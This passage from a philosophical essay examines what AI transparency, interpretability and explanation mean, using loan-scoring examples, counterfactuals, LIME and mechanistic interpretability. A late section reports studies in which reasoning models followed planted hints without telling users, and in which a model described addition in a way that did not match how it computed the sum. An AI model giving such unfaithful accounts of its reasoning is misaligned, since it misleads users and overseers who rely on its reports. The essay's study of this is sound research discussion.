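The bottom row shows how little model transparency requires. Researchers could write down the structure of the language model in case B on a few pages and still not know how it answers a question, because they would have described only the form of the function. Similarly, someone who says that a credit score has the form w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅ hasn't yet said whether missed payments matter. This notion suits Roscher and colleagues' purpose, since scientists have to describe a method before others can repeat it. But an inspector who ordered "a transparent model" in this sense would get nothing she didn't already have.

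### Does "interpretability" mean anything?

Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning", and he suspected that claims about which models have it were only quasi-scientific. The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that "interpretability" and related words lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Nobody can therefore tell, in her view, whether a technical property such as having few parameters captures the concept. She adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If other methods can achieve those ends, then people who describe the problem as a lack of interpretability have mistaken one possible solution for the problem.

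"Interpretability" is vague as most people use it, but that doesn't make it useless. Doctors can replace "healthy," which is also vague, with blood pressure or lung capacity whenever a decision depends on it. Lipton's levels allow researchers to do the same with "interpretability." For example, a researcher can choose a group of people and a time limit, then test whether they can compute a model's outputs by hand. This gives simulatability a definite meaning, at least for that group. A researcher who reports the result can leave open whether simulatability is what "interpretability" really means.

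Krishnan's point about ends is harder to answer. A bank can test for discrimination by comparing refusal rates between groups, without anyone understanding how the model works. But some faults are hard to find this way. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics would have received less of the treatment that kept them alive. Checking the model's predictions against more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern. But a doctor reading a list of what lowers the predicted risk would question why asthma was on it.

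Krishnan's defenders could reply that someone could find this fault without reading the model, by feeding it pairs of imaginary patients who differ only in whether they have asthma. That would work, but only if the tester already suspected asthma, and a medical record contains hundreds of items and a vast number of combinations. So interpretability is a means to an end, as Krishnan says, but it is particularly useful when nobody yet knows what to look for.

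### Having every parameter

The engineers who built the language model in case B have all its parameters, its training data and its training code. In AI3SD's recorded talk *Interpreting opacity*, the speaker finds it puzzling that designers in this position still call their systems opaque, since they seem to know everything that goes on inside them.

Creel points out that people can have every parameter of a model and still be unable to state the rule it has learned. They may also be unable to say how the training data led to those parameters. Philosophers can test what causes each problem by starting with a model that everyone finds transparent, such as the five-item score, and adding one suspect feature of neural networks at a time.

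On this test, size is enough by itself to make a model's outputs obscure, but non-linearity, fractional points and items without everyday names are not. Suppose the bank caps the points for years in the job at ten years. The score is now non-linear, but people can still follow it. They can also follow it if the bank uses fractional points, such as 1.37 per year, or an item without an everyday name, such as the sum of years in the job and years at the address. But if the bank adds items until there are 10,000 irregular weights, nobody can say in general why applicants get the results they do.

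Size doesn't make the *training* obscure, though. If each weight is an average that the bank worked out from its records, anyone with the records can recompute any weight separately. The trouble starts when a procedure adjusts the parameters a little after every case or small batch of cases, because then the order of the cases can matter. Take a single parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new value. If the values are 0 and then 8, it ends at 4. If they are 8 and then 0, it ends at 2. Neural networks usually learn from batches in random order. Unless someone has kept a record of that order, even an expert with all the data can't say how a network with only two parameters came to have them. (Some procedures of this kind provably reach the same result in any order, and they escape the problem.)

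The result about size needs a qualification, because the score that counts yes answers is just as large yet perfectly clear. A defender of the test could say that its 10,000 equal weights are really one parameter written 10,000 times. That seems right, but then "size" has to mean the length of the shortest accurate description, and counting a neural network's parameters doesn't give that length.

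A combination of features may also make a model opaque even if none of them would do so alone. In a weighted sum, 10,000 items have 10,000 separate effects. If the effect of each item can depend on any other, as it can in a neural network, there are also 49,995,000 pairs to consider, and then all the larger groups. So non-linearity doesn't make a small model opaque, but it can make a large one much more opaque.

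### What the network has learned

The extra dimension of opacity that Boge finds in AI concerns which information a network has learned to extract from the data, rather than how the network works. In his example from particle physics, physicists found that a neural network could sort collision data by whether they came from known or new particles. The network failed when they statistically removed information about the masses of certain particles that appear briefly during a decay. This indicated that it had been working out the masses for itself, although physicists use physical laws to infer them.

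The experiment partly answers the question of what the network learned, without tracing any calculations. This supports Boge's claim that the two questions are different. But the physicists could remove the masses only because they already knew that these masses distinguish the two kinds of data. If a network relied on a quantity that no physicist had thought of, nobody would know what to remove.

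In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim uses Boge's distinction to argue that many methods for explaining AI do little to settle what a model has learned. If so, a company could apply such a method correctly, report that its model is now less opaque, and still not know which patterns the model relies on.

Boge also denies that complexity is the whole cause. Even in rather small networks that people could inspect, he says, it isn't initially clear what the individual units do. Here is a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1:

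h₁ = max(0, a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

The expression max(0, …) replaces negative numbers with zero. Few people could say at a glance what this network is for. But there are only four possible inputs, and trying them all shows that the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The unit h₂ cancels the total when both inputs are 1.

So Boge is right that a small network can be "initially" unclear, but here the difficulty lasts only a few minutes, because someone can try all four inputs. Nobody can try every input to a large network, so size may be what makes the opacity last, even if it isn't what causes it. Someone also has to recognise the pattern. A person without the idea of "exactly one" could write down all four results and still not know what the network had learned.

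Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. He calls opacity *shallow* when the people affected don't know the reasons for a result but the institution could find them, as in case A. He calls it *standard* when the experts don't know either, as in case B. *Deep* opacity concerns things he thinks even ideal experts can't know, so nobody can remove it. His main example concerns data. Suppose a bank publishes its old loan records without names. If only one borrower in the records earned €32,000 and had spent four years in her job and seven at her address, a colleague who knows those facts can find her entry and learn that she missed a payment. No expert can foresee every other dataset or future method that might reveal such information.

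An interpretable model doesn't remove deep opacity, which can affect even a bank whose score has only five items. But this is also a reason to doubt that deep opacity is a lack of transparency in the model. The bank knows exactly how its score works but not what strangers might one day infer from its records, and the same problem arises with records that involve no model, such as a parish register. This ignorance isn't always complete, either. Müller describes differential privacy, a family of methods that add carefully measured random noise to data or to answers about them. These methods can guarantee in advance that nobody will be able to trace the results back to an individual.

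### How a language model adds 36 and 59

None of this shows that standard opacity must last. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to remove it by finding the computations a network has learned. They can't do this just by examining one unit at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that networks usually spread each feature over many units, and that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. For example, researchers can't usefully label a unit that is active for both legal contracts and pictures of fruit.

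Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to get round this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced part of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute that was trained to reproduce what the part computed but had units that were easier to name. For a given prompt, they could then trace which of the new units influenced which others on the way to the answer. They tested many of these traces by suppressing or boosting the matching activity in the original model and checking whether its output changed as they expected.

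One of the prompts asked for the sum of 36 and 59. At school, children learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers found that the model instead used two paths at the same time. One used the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a total of around 92. The other used only the last digits, applying what was in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

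When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to describe addition from texts that explain it, and had learned to add in some other way during training. Its description of addition was correct but didn't show how the model itself had reached the answer.

The study answers both of Boge's questions for this small piece of behaviour. The researchers learned how the model reached 95 and what it had acquired, which was a table of last digits and a rough way of estimating size. They found the same last-digit units active when nobody had asked for a sum, for example when the model had to predict a year in a journal reference. In Creel's terms, they gained some functional transparency, which the parameters alone had not given them.

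They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, so the figure doesn't estimate how much of the model people can understand, and even a successful trace captured only part of what the model was doing. For the rest of the prompts, they couldn't say how the model reached its answer, even though they were experts with access to every parameter and a tool built for the purpose.

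*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour after years of effort because it rests on a flawed assumption. The article notes that in March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, until then their leading method. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-describes another network's activity using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. The charge of failure is too strong, since the addition study does provide insight into one kind of behaviour, but a weaker version is more plausible. An inspector learns little about how a model would assess a loan application from knowing how it adds two-digit numbers, and nobody has shown that many such findings would add up to an understanding of the whole model.

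Whether the findings could add up depends on whether they are much shorter than the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that good mechanistic explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. The last-digit table is an example, because a hundred pairs of digits cover the endings of every possible sum. Researchers can't tell from a language model's parameter count how much of what it does has short descriptions like this one. If most of it does, the model resembles the score that counts yeses, and its billions of parameters have made it look more obscure than it is. If much of it doesn't, the model resembles the score with 10,000 irregular weights, except that the effects also depend on one another.

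The addition study supplies, on a small scale, the kind of higher-level description that Beisbart says researchers lack. If transparency is defined by what people can know, this part of the model was transparent before anyone looked inside, even though the model falls far short of Lipton's test of simulatability.

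## Does a system become transparent by being explained?

The language model that added 36 and 59 gave a clear explanation of its answer, but the explanation did not describe how it had reached that answer. So anyone who defines transparency in terms of explanation has to say which explanations count. Two philosophers have tried to do so, one using the notion of understanding and the other the notion of a cause.

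### Understanding and causes

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defines the field's main terms through understanding. A model is *transparent* to a stakeholder (someone who builds the system, uses it or is affected by it) if and only if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree. He gives *interpretable* the same definition. A model is *explainable* to a stakeholder if and only if it comes with a post-hoc method whose output puts the stakeholder in a position to understand why the system made its decision.

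He then says that grasping an explanation of an event is enough to understand why it happened. On his account, an explanation is information about the causal patterns behind the event. Someone grasps it if she accepts it and can use it, for example to work out what a different input would have led to.

One of Fleisher's arguments for these definitions is that they bring order to a confused vocabulary. The definitions also cover Burrell's three obstacles (secrecy, illiteracy and the mismatch with human reasoning), since each leaves someone unable to understand the model.

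That is true, but it doesn't show that transparency is understanding. Darkness, a dirty window and a blindfold can each stop a person seeing the garden, but only the dirt makes the window less transparent. Someone who thinks transparency concerns the system's workings can say the same about the three obstacles, which are different defects with the same effect.

The definitions also differ in that a transparent *model* has to be understandable, while an explainable system only needs to come with something that helps people understand its *decisions*. The rejected applicant in case C knows that €4,000 more income would have got her the loan, so she understands something about why the bank refused her, but she hardly understands the network. Fleisher thinks people in this debate want to understand why a system made a decision, which brings the two definitions closer together. He doesn't settle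 how many decisions she would have to understand before she understood the model, so a lot depends on what "to a sufficient degree" means.

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, treats transparency as a matter of degree, with no threshold. On his account, an AI system is transparent to a person to the extent that she is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes, and opaque to her to the extent that she isn't. He mostly follows a standard theory of causal explanation, on which X explains Y if changing X, while holding the other causes fixed, goes along with a change in Y or in the chance of Y. If better references would have got a candidate the job, her poor references explain why she didn't get it. She can grasp this without knowing the mechanism, just as people know what a volume switch does without knowing how it works.

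Vaassen's main argument concerns what people lose without such explanations. Suppose a government uses an algorithm called GOV-1 to fill all its jobs, and it picks better candidates than any human team could. It is fair, people trust it, and rejected candidates can ask for a second opinion. A student who wants a government job still doesn't know whether to work for high grades or spend a year abroad. She can't plan her life properly because she doesn't know what affects the outcome. For Vaassen, opacity consists in this ignorance rather than causing it.

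The student needs causal information, but she could get it from a careers adviser who had sent GOV-1 thousands of invented applications and noted the results without looking inside the program. Vaassen accepts this consequence and recommends methods that record how a system's outputs vary with its inputs, without examining its internals. On his account, then, people can make a system more transparent without learning anything about its internal steps.

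### One explanation for two models

Counterfactual explanations, like those in case C, are the clearest example of explaining a system without revealing its internal workings. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) define them as statements that the system returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂, …, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′, … and all the others had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible.

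Wachter and colleagues say that such statements describe how a decision depends on facts outside the system and don't convey the system's internal logic. They see this as an advantage, because a modern model's internal state is extremely hard to convey to a lay person. But such an explanation can leave much unexplained, as a small example shows.

Suppose a bank looks only at yearly income and missed payments, and its form allows an applicant to enter 0, 1 or 2 missed payments. Model 1 takes the income in thousands of euros, i, and subtracts 10 for each missed payment, m:

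s = i − 10m

It approves the loan if s is at least 20. Model 2 looks up the minimum income in a list and compares the applicant's income with it, without doing any arithmetic.

| Missed payments | Minimum income in model 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | €20,000 |
| 1 | €30,000 |
| 2 | €40,000 |

An applicant earns €26,000 and has missed one payment. Model 1 calculates 26 − 10 = 16, which is below 20, and refuses the loan. Model 2 finds the minimum of €30,000 and also refuses the loan. Both models would have approved the loan if she had earned €4,000 more. They would also have approved it if she had missed no payments, because 26 is above 20. The two models agree on every application that the form allows, so every counterfactual statement about those applications is true of both models or of neither. Even someone who knew all these statements couldn't tell which model the bank was using.

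Suppose the bank changes its form to accept "three" as the number of missed payments, and model 2 uses the last line of its list for any number above 2. An applicant with an income of €45,000 and three missed payments scores 45 − 30 = 15 on model 1, which refuses her. Model 2 still requires only €40,000, so it approves her. A programmer who had read the two models could have predicted this difference, but someone who had only collected explanations from the old form couldn't have.

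Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, draws the same distinction for surrogate models. A surrogate is a simpler model trained to give approximately the same outputs as a complicated one for the same inputs. He thinks the simplest surrogates, such as short lists of rules, can help lay people understand the complicated model, but only at what he calls the computational level. These people learn roughly which outputs go with which inputs, but nothing about the algorithm that connects them.

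The explanations of the two loan models are also perfectly accurate, yet they don't make the models transparent. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) makes this point about counterfactuals in general, which correctly identify small changes that would alter the output but don't make the algorithm transparent. He is responding to Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who argue that explanation tools can never make a black box transparent. On their view, a person who relies on such a tool needs a reason to think that it describes the black box correctly, so she has to make the tool transparent first, which raises the same problem again. Buijsman replies that some tools can be checked without another tool. For example, one can check a counterfactual by entering the changed application and seeing what the model does.

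Vaassen has a good reply to the example of the two models, which is that internal steps are causes too. In model 1 the total of 16 is among the causes of the refusal, while model 2 never computes a total. Someone who knows about the total can grasp one more causal explanation, so model 1 is more transparent to her. His definition can therefore distinguish the two models, even though counterfactuals about the application can't. But this reply brings his account much closer to a system-centred one. If internal steps count, then learning how a system works always makes it more transparent, and the kind of explanation the student wanted from GOV-1 gives only part of what there is to know.

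### Explanations that get the model wrong

Many post-hoc explanations are less accurate than a counterfactual that someone has checked. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to using them for serious decisions at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because an explanation that was completely faithful to the model would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

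The first argument works against surrogates that imitate the whole model, but not against a single counterfactual, which can be short, incomplete and true. The second argument, if anything, understates the problem, because a surrogate can agree with a model and still give the wrong reason. Suppose a model predicts that anyone with three or more earlier arrests will be arrested again. In one racial group 90 of 100 people have that many arrests, and in another 10 of 100 do. A surrogate that uses only race, and predicts a new arrest for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, agrees with the model in 90 + 90 = 180 of the 200 cases. It explains all 200 predictions by race. But the model never uses race, so all 200 explanations are wrong, including the 180 where the predictions match.

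Rudin thinks ProPublica, a news organisation, may have made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a secret commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race was a factor in the model, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She proposes calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

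Fleisher responds to what he calls the rationalization objection, which he attributes to Rudin and others. He accepts that a tool such as LIME computes something very different from the model it explains and sometimes disagrees with it. But he rejects the conclusion that such a tool gives people no significant understanding, arguing that scientists gain understanding from inaccurate models all the time.

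One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T (R is a constant). The law falsely treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another, but a student who learns it understands why heating gas in a sealed tank raises its pressure. Philosophers of science call such a deliberate falsehood an *idealisation*. Another model, which explains why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours, assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce without sex. This assumption removes the effects of chance and genetics, so that biologists can see what the bats gain in the long run by returning favours.

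LIME's weighted sums have similar virtues, according to Fleisher. They are simple enough to follow, they give unimportant items a weight of exactly zero so that the reader knows to ignore them, and they concentrate on small changes to the input, which are the changes an applicant is most likely to be able to make. Suppose that a network scores some applicants as i²/10, where i is income in thousands of euros. Around an income of 20, where the score is 40, LIME would approximate the network with something close to the straight line 40 + 4(i − 20). At 21 the line gives 44, close to the network's 44.1, but at 40 it gives 120 when the network gives 160. The line is false, but an applicant with an income of 20 can learn from it roughly how much a small rise in income would raise her score.

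A tool of this kind sometimes reveals something nobody knew. Fleisher mentions a model that seemed good at telling photographs of wolves from those of huskies. LIME showed that the model was relying on the snow in the background, which happened to appear with wolves in the training pictures. LIME gave a false account of how the model calculated its answers, but it correctly identified the snow as what made the difference.

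This seems to me the answer to the claim that no inaccurate explanation can be any good.

It doesn't justify the surrogate that used only race, because race made no difference to the predictions of the model being explained. The surrogate's maker fitted it to existing records, in which race and arrests are correlated. LIME alters the input and measures how the model's output changes, so it has a much better chance of separating the effect of race from that of arrests.

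*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) also compares these tools with scientific models, but warns that a simplified model can mislead lay people who take it as an explanation of how the system works. To rely on it, they would have to know where it is accurate. Engineers know that Newton's physics is accurate enough for bridges but not for satellite navigation. An applicant who receives a chart of the items that counted most doesn't know how much her income could change before the chart became inaccurate.

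Fleisher admits that the tools often fall short. Different methods can identify different items as the most important for the same decision. Páez reports that adding a constant to all the input data makes several methods give incorrect explanations, even though it doesn't affect the model's performance. So Fleisher has shown that an inaccurate explanation *can* give understanding, but showing that a particular tool does so requires testing it, as it did with the gas law.

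### A complete record and a fair lottery

If transparency and explanation are the same, there also can't be transparency without explanation. A complete record of a computation looks like a counterexample. Vaassen imagines giving a rejected candidate an account that is true but no use to her: her application activated node 64879508, which activated one node and inhibited another, and this pattern leads to a rejection.

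Part of the trouble is that a record describes only what happened. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, research on explanation suggests that "why" questions call for answers that are contrastive (explaining why one thing happened instead of another) and selective (giving only the few causes that matter). Suppose model 1 records the values it computed for the applicant with €26,000: 26, 1, 10, 16, refuse. She can't tell from these numbers whether the 10 is a penalty for her missed payment or a deduction that everybody gets, in which case a clean payment history would not have helped her.

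If the record also listed the operations, she could settle the matter by redoing the sum with no missed payments. For a large network, she would need a computer to do that, and she would get her answer by comparing the two runs, not by reading the record of either one.

But this counterexample is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks transparency is understanding will deny that an unreadable record makes anything transparent, and most people would probably agree. Creel's term "run transparency" fits the record better, but Creel never claimed that run transparency was all the transparency anyone could want.

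A lottery shows that a system can be transparent even when nobody can explain why it produced one outcome instead of another. Suppose a bank has 10 loans for 100 qualified applicants and picks the winners with a device that measures radioactive decay. It publishes the design, and everyone can follow it. If Anna gets a loan and Ben doesn't, Ben is most likely to ask why she won instead of him. Nothing explains that, because the device is random, but the procedure is still transparent because the bank has hidden nothing and everyone can understand how it works.

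Vaassen's definition is compatible with the lottery case, since it only requires people to be in a position to grasp the causal explanations that exist. It also fits the case of the loan manager who knows the whole points scheme before anyone has applied. Vaassen points out that causal explanations can be hypothetical, such as "if she applied this year, she would fail because she hasn't finished her degree", so they can be available before there is any decision to explain. The two cases do rule out the simpler view that a system is transparent only if someone explains its decisions. A definition based on explanation has to be about the explanations people *could* grasp, which brings it close to saying that they could know how the system works.

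### Explanation as conversation

The sociologist Elena Esposito separates explanation from transparency. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito 2023), she describes transparency as a passive feature that some systems have because of how they are built, and explanation as something a system has to do. She treats explanation as a form of communication, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people never share their thoughts when they communicate. Each person builds their own understanding from what the other says.

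Esposito thinks that machines should explain themselves the way people do. A colleague who explains why she missed a meeting restates what she did in terms her listeners can understand, without revealing what her neurons were doing. An explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or ask for more. The process that produces it can be quite different from the process it explains, and the machine can remain completely opaque.

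This describes a good deal of ordinary explanation, and it shows why people who want to contest a decision may not need to see inside the system. But an explanation can pass this test of success without being true. Suppose the bank in case C tells an applicant that her income was too low when the network had counted her postcode against her. She understands the letter and objects by sending her latest payslip. The conversation has gone well by this test, even though she is arguing about the wrong thing. Esposito can't be indifferent to this, since she says that an explanation must be credible and should let people exercise control, but a false letter can be credible. Fleisher is stricter. He says that if the decision rested on something other than the reasons the bank gave, the bank has not respected the applicant's right to an explanation, however well she understands what it told her.

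Whether the letter is true depends on what the network did. So even someone who accepts Esposito's account of explanation needs a separate word for knowledge of the system, and "transparency" is the obvious candidate.

*A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021), a plan for a study of how well such mechanisms work, makes this separation in its definitions. It defines transparency as "providing insight into an ML model" and explainability as translating that insight into something a human can understand. The insight can concern the model's behaviour or how it was made, including where the data came from and who is responsible for monitoring the model. The paper's example uses SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input feature contributed to an output. An ordinary user might get a ranking of the most important features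 and an engineer a separate plot for every feature, both based on the same SHAP values.

The proposal fits case D, where the bank publishes its code but nobody translates it for the applicants. It also gives a sensible reason why even a simple model needs explaining, since someone still has to decide how to present it. But it doesn't separate transparency from explanation cleanly. "Insight" usually means that somebody has understood something, so it's odd to say that a company has provided insight before anyone can follow the information. Lucic and colleagues also count counterfactuals and LIME as sources of transparency, although most writers call these explanations. The distinction would be clearer if transparency concerned information about the system, and explanation concerned how someone uses that information to answer a question.

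### Language models that explain themselves

Esposito's idea of a machine that explains itself in conversation is no longer hypothetical. Many language models now write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, a text of intermediate steps that reads like an explanation of the answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the causal factors that produced the output (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026).

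A common way to test this is to add a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours a wrong answer. If the hint leads a model to choose that answer, the researchers know one thing that influenced it and can check whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applies this test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. For each of 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, the study checks whether words related to the hint appear in the chain of thought and in the answer the user sees.

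| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models mentioned the hint in their chains of thought in almost nine out of ten cases, but in their answers in about a third. So they usually wrote about the hint without telling the user about it.

These figures probably overstate how often the chains of thought admit to using the hint, because a keyword match can also count cases where the model mentions the hint, says that it will ignore it, and follows it anyway. An earlier study by Anthropic found much lower rates of disclosure, although later papers summarise it differently. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* gives rates as low as 25% for some types of hint, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives less than 20%. Planted hints are also artificial. *Lie to Me*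 (2026) notes that faithfulness in such tests differs from faithfulness in ordinary use, though it adds that researchers have often found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use too.

The hint test applies Vaassen's theory of causes. The researchers change one thing, leave the rest alone and see whether the model's answer changes. They learn from this what influenced the model, which they need to know before they can judge the model's own explanation. A user who has only the explanation can't tell whether it is faithful.

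She could ask the model follow-up questions, as Esposito would suggest. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a similar test. The researchers collected solutions in which a model had taken an illogical shortcut without disclosing it, then asked the same model, in a separate session, to look for illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found one in each of its 13 faulty solutions. The study takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But the model also raised false alarms on 40 of the other 56 questions, so a user who asked it to check its work would usually be told there was an error, whether or not there was one.

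A chain of thought may be better understood as part of the model's computation than as an explanation of it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to regard it as an "externalized computational state", like the figures that someone jots down during a long sum. On this view, reading a chain of thought is closer to reading a record of the run than to receiving an answer to a question. It shows how the model reached its answer only where the model used what it had written. Researchers can test this by cutting the text short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. The evidence is mixed. The paper cites findings that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but also that models often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. Text written after that point played no part in producing the answer, even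 if it is a good argument for it.

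## Is transparency always transparency to someone, for some purpose?

A researcher who can cut a chain of thought short and rerun the model can find out whether the text contributed to the answer, but a user who only reads the text can't. On a pragmatist account, the model is therefore more transparent to the researcher than to the user, and asking how transparent it is in itself makes no more sense than asking how far away Paris is without saying from where. On a system-centred account, the model is equally transparent to both, and the researcher is in a better position to study it.

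### A thing, an audience and a purpose

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, give an explicit pragmatist definition of transparency as a state of affairs involving something people want to know about (X), an audience (A) and a purpose (P). On their definition, X is transparent when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to A, and is sufficient for A to achieve P. X can be an algorithm, a decision procedure or a whole organisation.

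Information is *available* if it exists at all. It is *accessible* if the audience can find and obtain it, so a fact in a footnote that web searches don't turn up is not very accessible. It is *understandable* if people can grasp how its parts connect. Hayes and colleagues judge this both objectively, by whether an expert could grasp the connections, and subjectively, by whether this particular audience could. Information is *relevant* to the extent that it answers the audience's question. They don't define "sufficient" separately, but it presumably means that the audience needs no further information to achieve its purpose.

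Each of these conditions can fail on its own. Suppose a loan applicant wants to check that the bank scored her correctly. If a memory fault changed her total and the computer kept no log, the information she needs isn't available to anyone. In case A the points scheme exists, but she can't get it. In case D she can download it but can't read the code. In case C she understands the statement she receives, which tells her that €4,000 more income would have changed the result, but it isn't sufficient for checking whether the network also counted her postcode. The statement is sufficient if she only wants to know what pay rise would have got her the loan, so case C is transparent to her for that purpose but not for checking her score.

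Sufficiency is the main condition in this definition. Information that the applicant can't obtain or follow isn't sufficient *for her*, so the other conditions list ways in which information can fail to be sufficient. The list is still useful because the bank can use it to identify what to fix.

Hayes and colleagues also argue that transparency differs from openness, which is an attitude that only people and organisations can have. When Edward Snowden leaked documents about the US National Security Agency's surveillance, the agency became more transparent without being open. This is a good argument against defining transparency as voluntary disclosure. It doesn't show that transparency needs an audience and a purpose, since someone with a system-centred account can also say that a leak reveals workings that already existed.

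Hayes and colleagues sometimes use "transparent" without mentioning an audience. They say that deep learning algorithms may never be completely transparent, but that this needn't prevent what they call *moral transparency*, whose purpose is to give an account of how something supports or conflicts with relevant values. A bank might be able to show that its network treats applicants fairly even if nobody can follow the network's computations. The phrase "never completely transparent" seems to describe the algorithm itself, so they apparently need the system-centred sense of transparency as well as their own.

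### Six roles around one loan model

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) concludes that a computing system is opaque only to somebody, never in itself, because Humphreys's definition of opacity mentions an agent who lacks knowledge. Humphreys had not said which elements of a process are "epistemically relevant", and Zednik proposes that they are the ones an agent can cite to explain the system's output or another of its elements. An engineer might cite the network's weights, while an applicant would cite her income.

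He then asks who needs to know what about a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone. He matches six roles listed by Tomsett and colleagues to kinds of question that David Marr distinguished in cognitive science. A *what* question asks which outputs the system gives for which inputs. A *why* question, in Marr's special sense, asks what in the outside world the system is responding to. A *how* question asks about the internal steps.

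| Role | An example of what they need to know | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, who types in the data | the order of year, month and day in a date of birth | what |
| Executor, who acts on the output | that an output of 0.794 means a high risk | why |
| Decision subject, who applied for the loan | which factors led to the refusal | why |
| Data subject, whose records trained the model | which personal data the training records contain | why |
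| Examiner, who checks for compliance | whether a foreign birthplace raises the estimated risk | why |
| Creator, who builds and maintains the system | which internal variables to change | mainly how |

A well-known story, which Zednik thinks is probably apocryphal, illustrates the difference between "what" and "why". A neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs, but all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. Someone could know every label the network gave and still not know that it was responding to the weather. A commander deciding whether to fire needs to know that, but doesn't need to know the network's weights. Zednik therefore says that many people make a system transparent to themselves by looking at its environment rather than inside it.

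Zednik is right that people in different roles need different facts. But each fact in the table is true no matter who asks, so a defender of a system-centred account could accept the whole table as a list of who needs which facts. Zednik must also claim that a system is opaque to a person whenever she lacks the facts her role requires. That claim has some odd results. For example, if a bank teller doesn't know how to enter a date of birth on her first day, the system is opaque to her until she reads the instructions on the screen.

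Beisbart's point that opacity requires a barrier to knowledge, not just ignorance, would resolve the teller example. Zednik could accept this point and remain a pragmatist, because barriers also differ between people. For example, the instructions might be in a language that one teller can read and another can't.

It's harder to say who decides what each role needs. Zednik thinks applicants should get answers to "why" questions but not "how" questions, because their personal data belong to them, whereas the processes that handle the data belong to the company that provides the system. This argument about ownership doesn't settle what would be useful to an applicant. The applicant whose score changed because of a memory fault needs to know exactly how the program reached its total.

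### Theories of explanation

Zednik talks interchangeably about explaining a system and making it transparent. Several other pragmatists write only about explanation, so it's easy to overestimate how many people think *transparency* depends on an audience.

According to Nyrup and Robinson's *explanatory pragmatism*, a framework for explainable AI, whether something is explainable depends on the context, the audience and the purpose, so engineers have no single property of explainability to measure and maximise. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) revise the framework and describe explanation as a goal-directed activity in a particular situation. In *Putting Explainable AI in Context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) draw on the original framework to discuss medicine. They think that post-hoc explanations are often most useful to engineers, while doctors need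 an "institutional explanation" of why a system is reliable, suited to its task and calibrated to the place where they use it. Such an explanation could fully satisfy a doctor without telling them how the system works.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts non-pragmatic theories, on which an explanation is the correct answer to a question, with pragmatic theories, on which it is a good answer for someone to give to a particular audience. On a pragmatic theory, a correct answer can be a bad one if the audience can't understand it. The paper prefers pragmatic theories for AI because users' understanding matters, but it describes keeping such a theory from becoming merely subjective as an unsolved problem.

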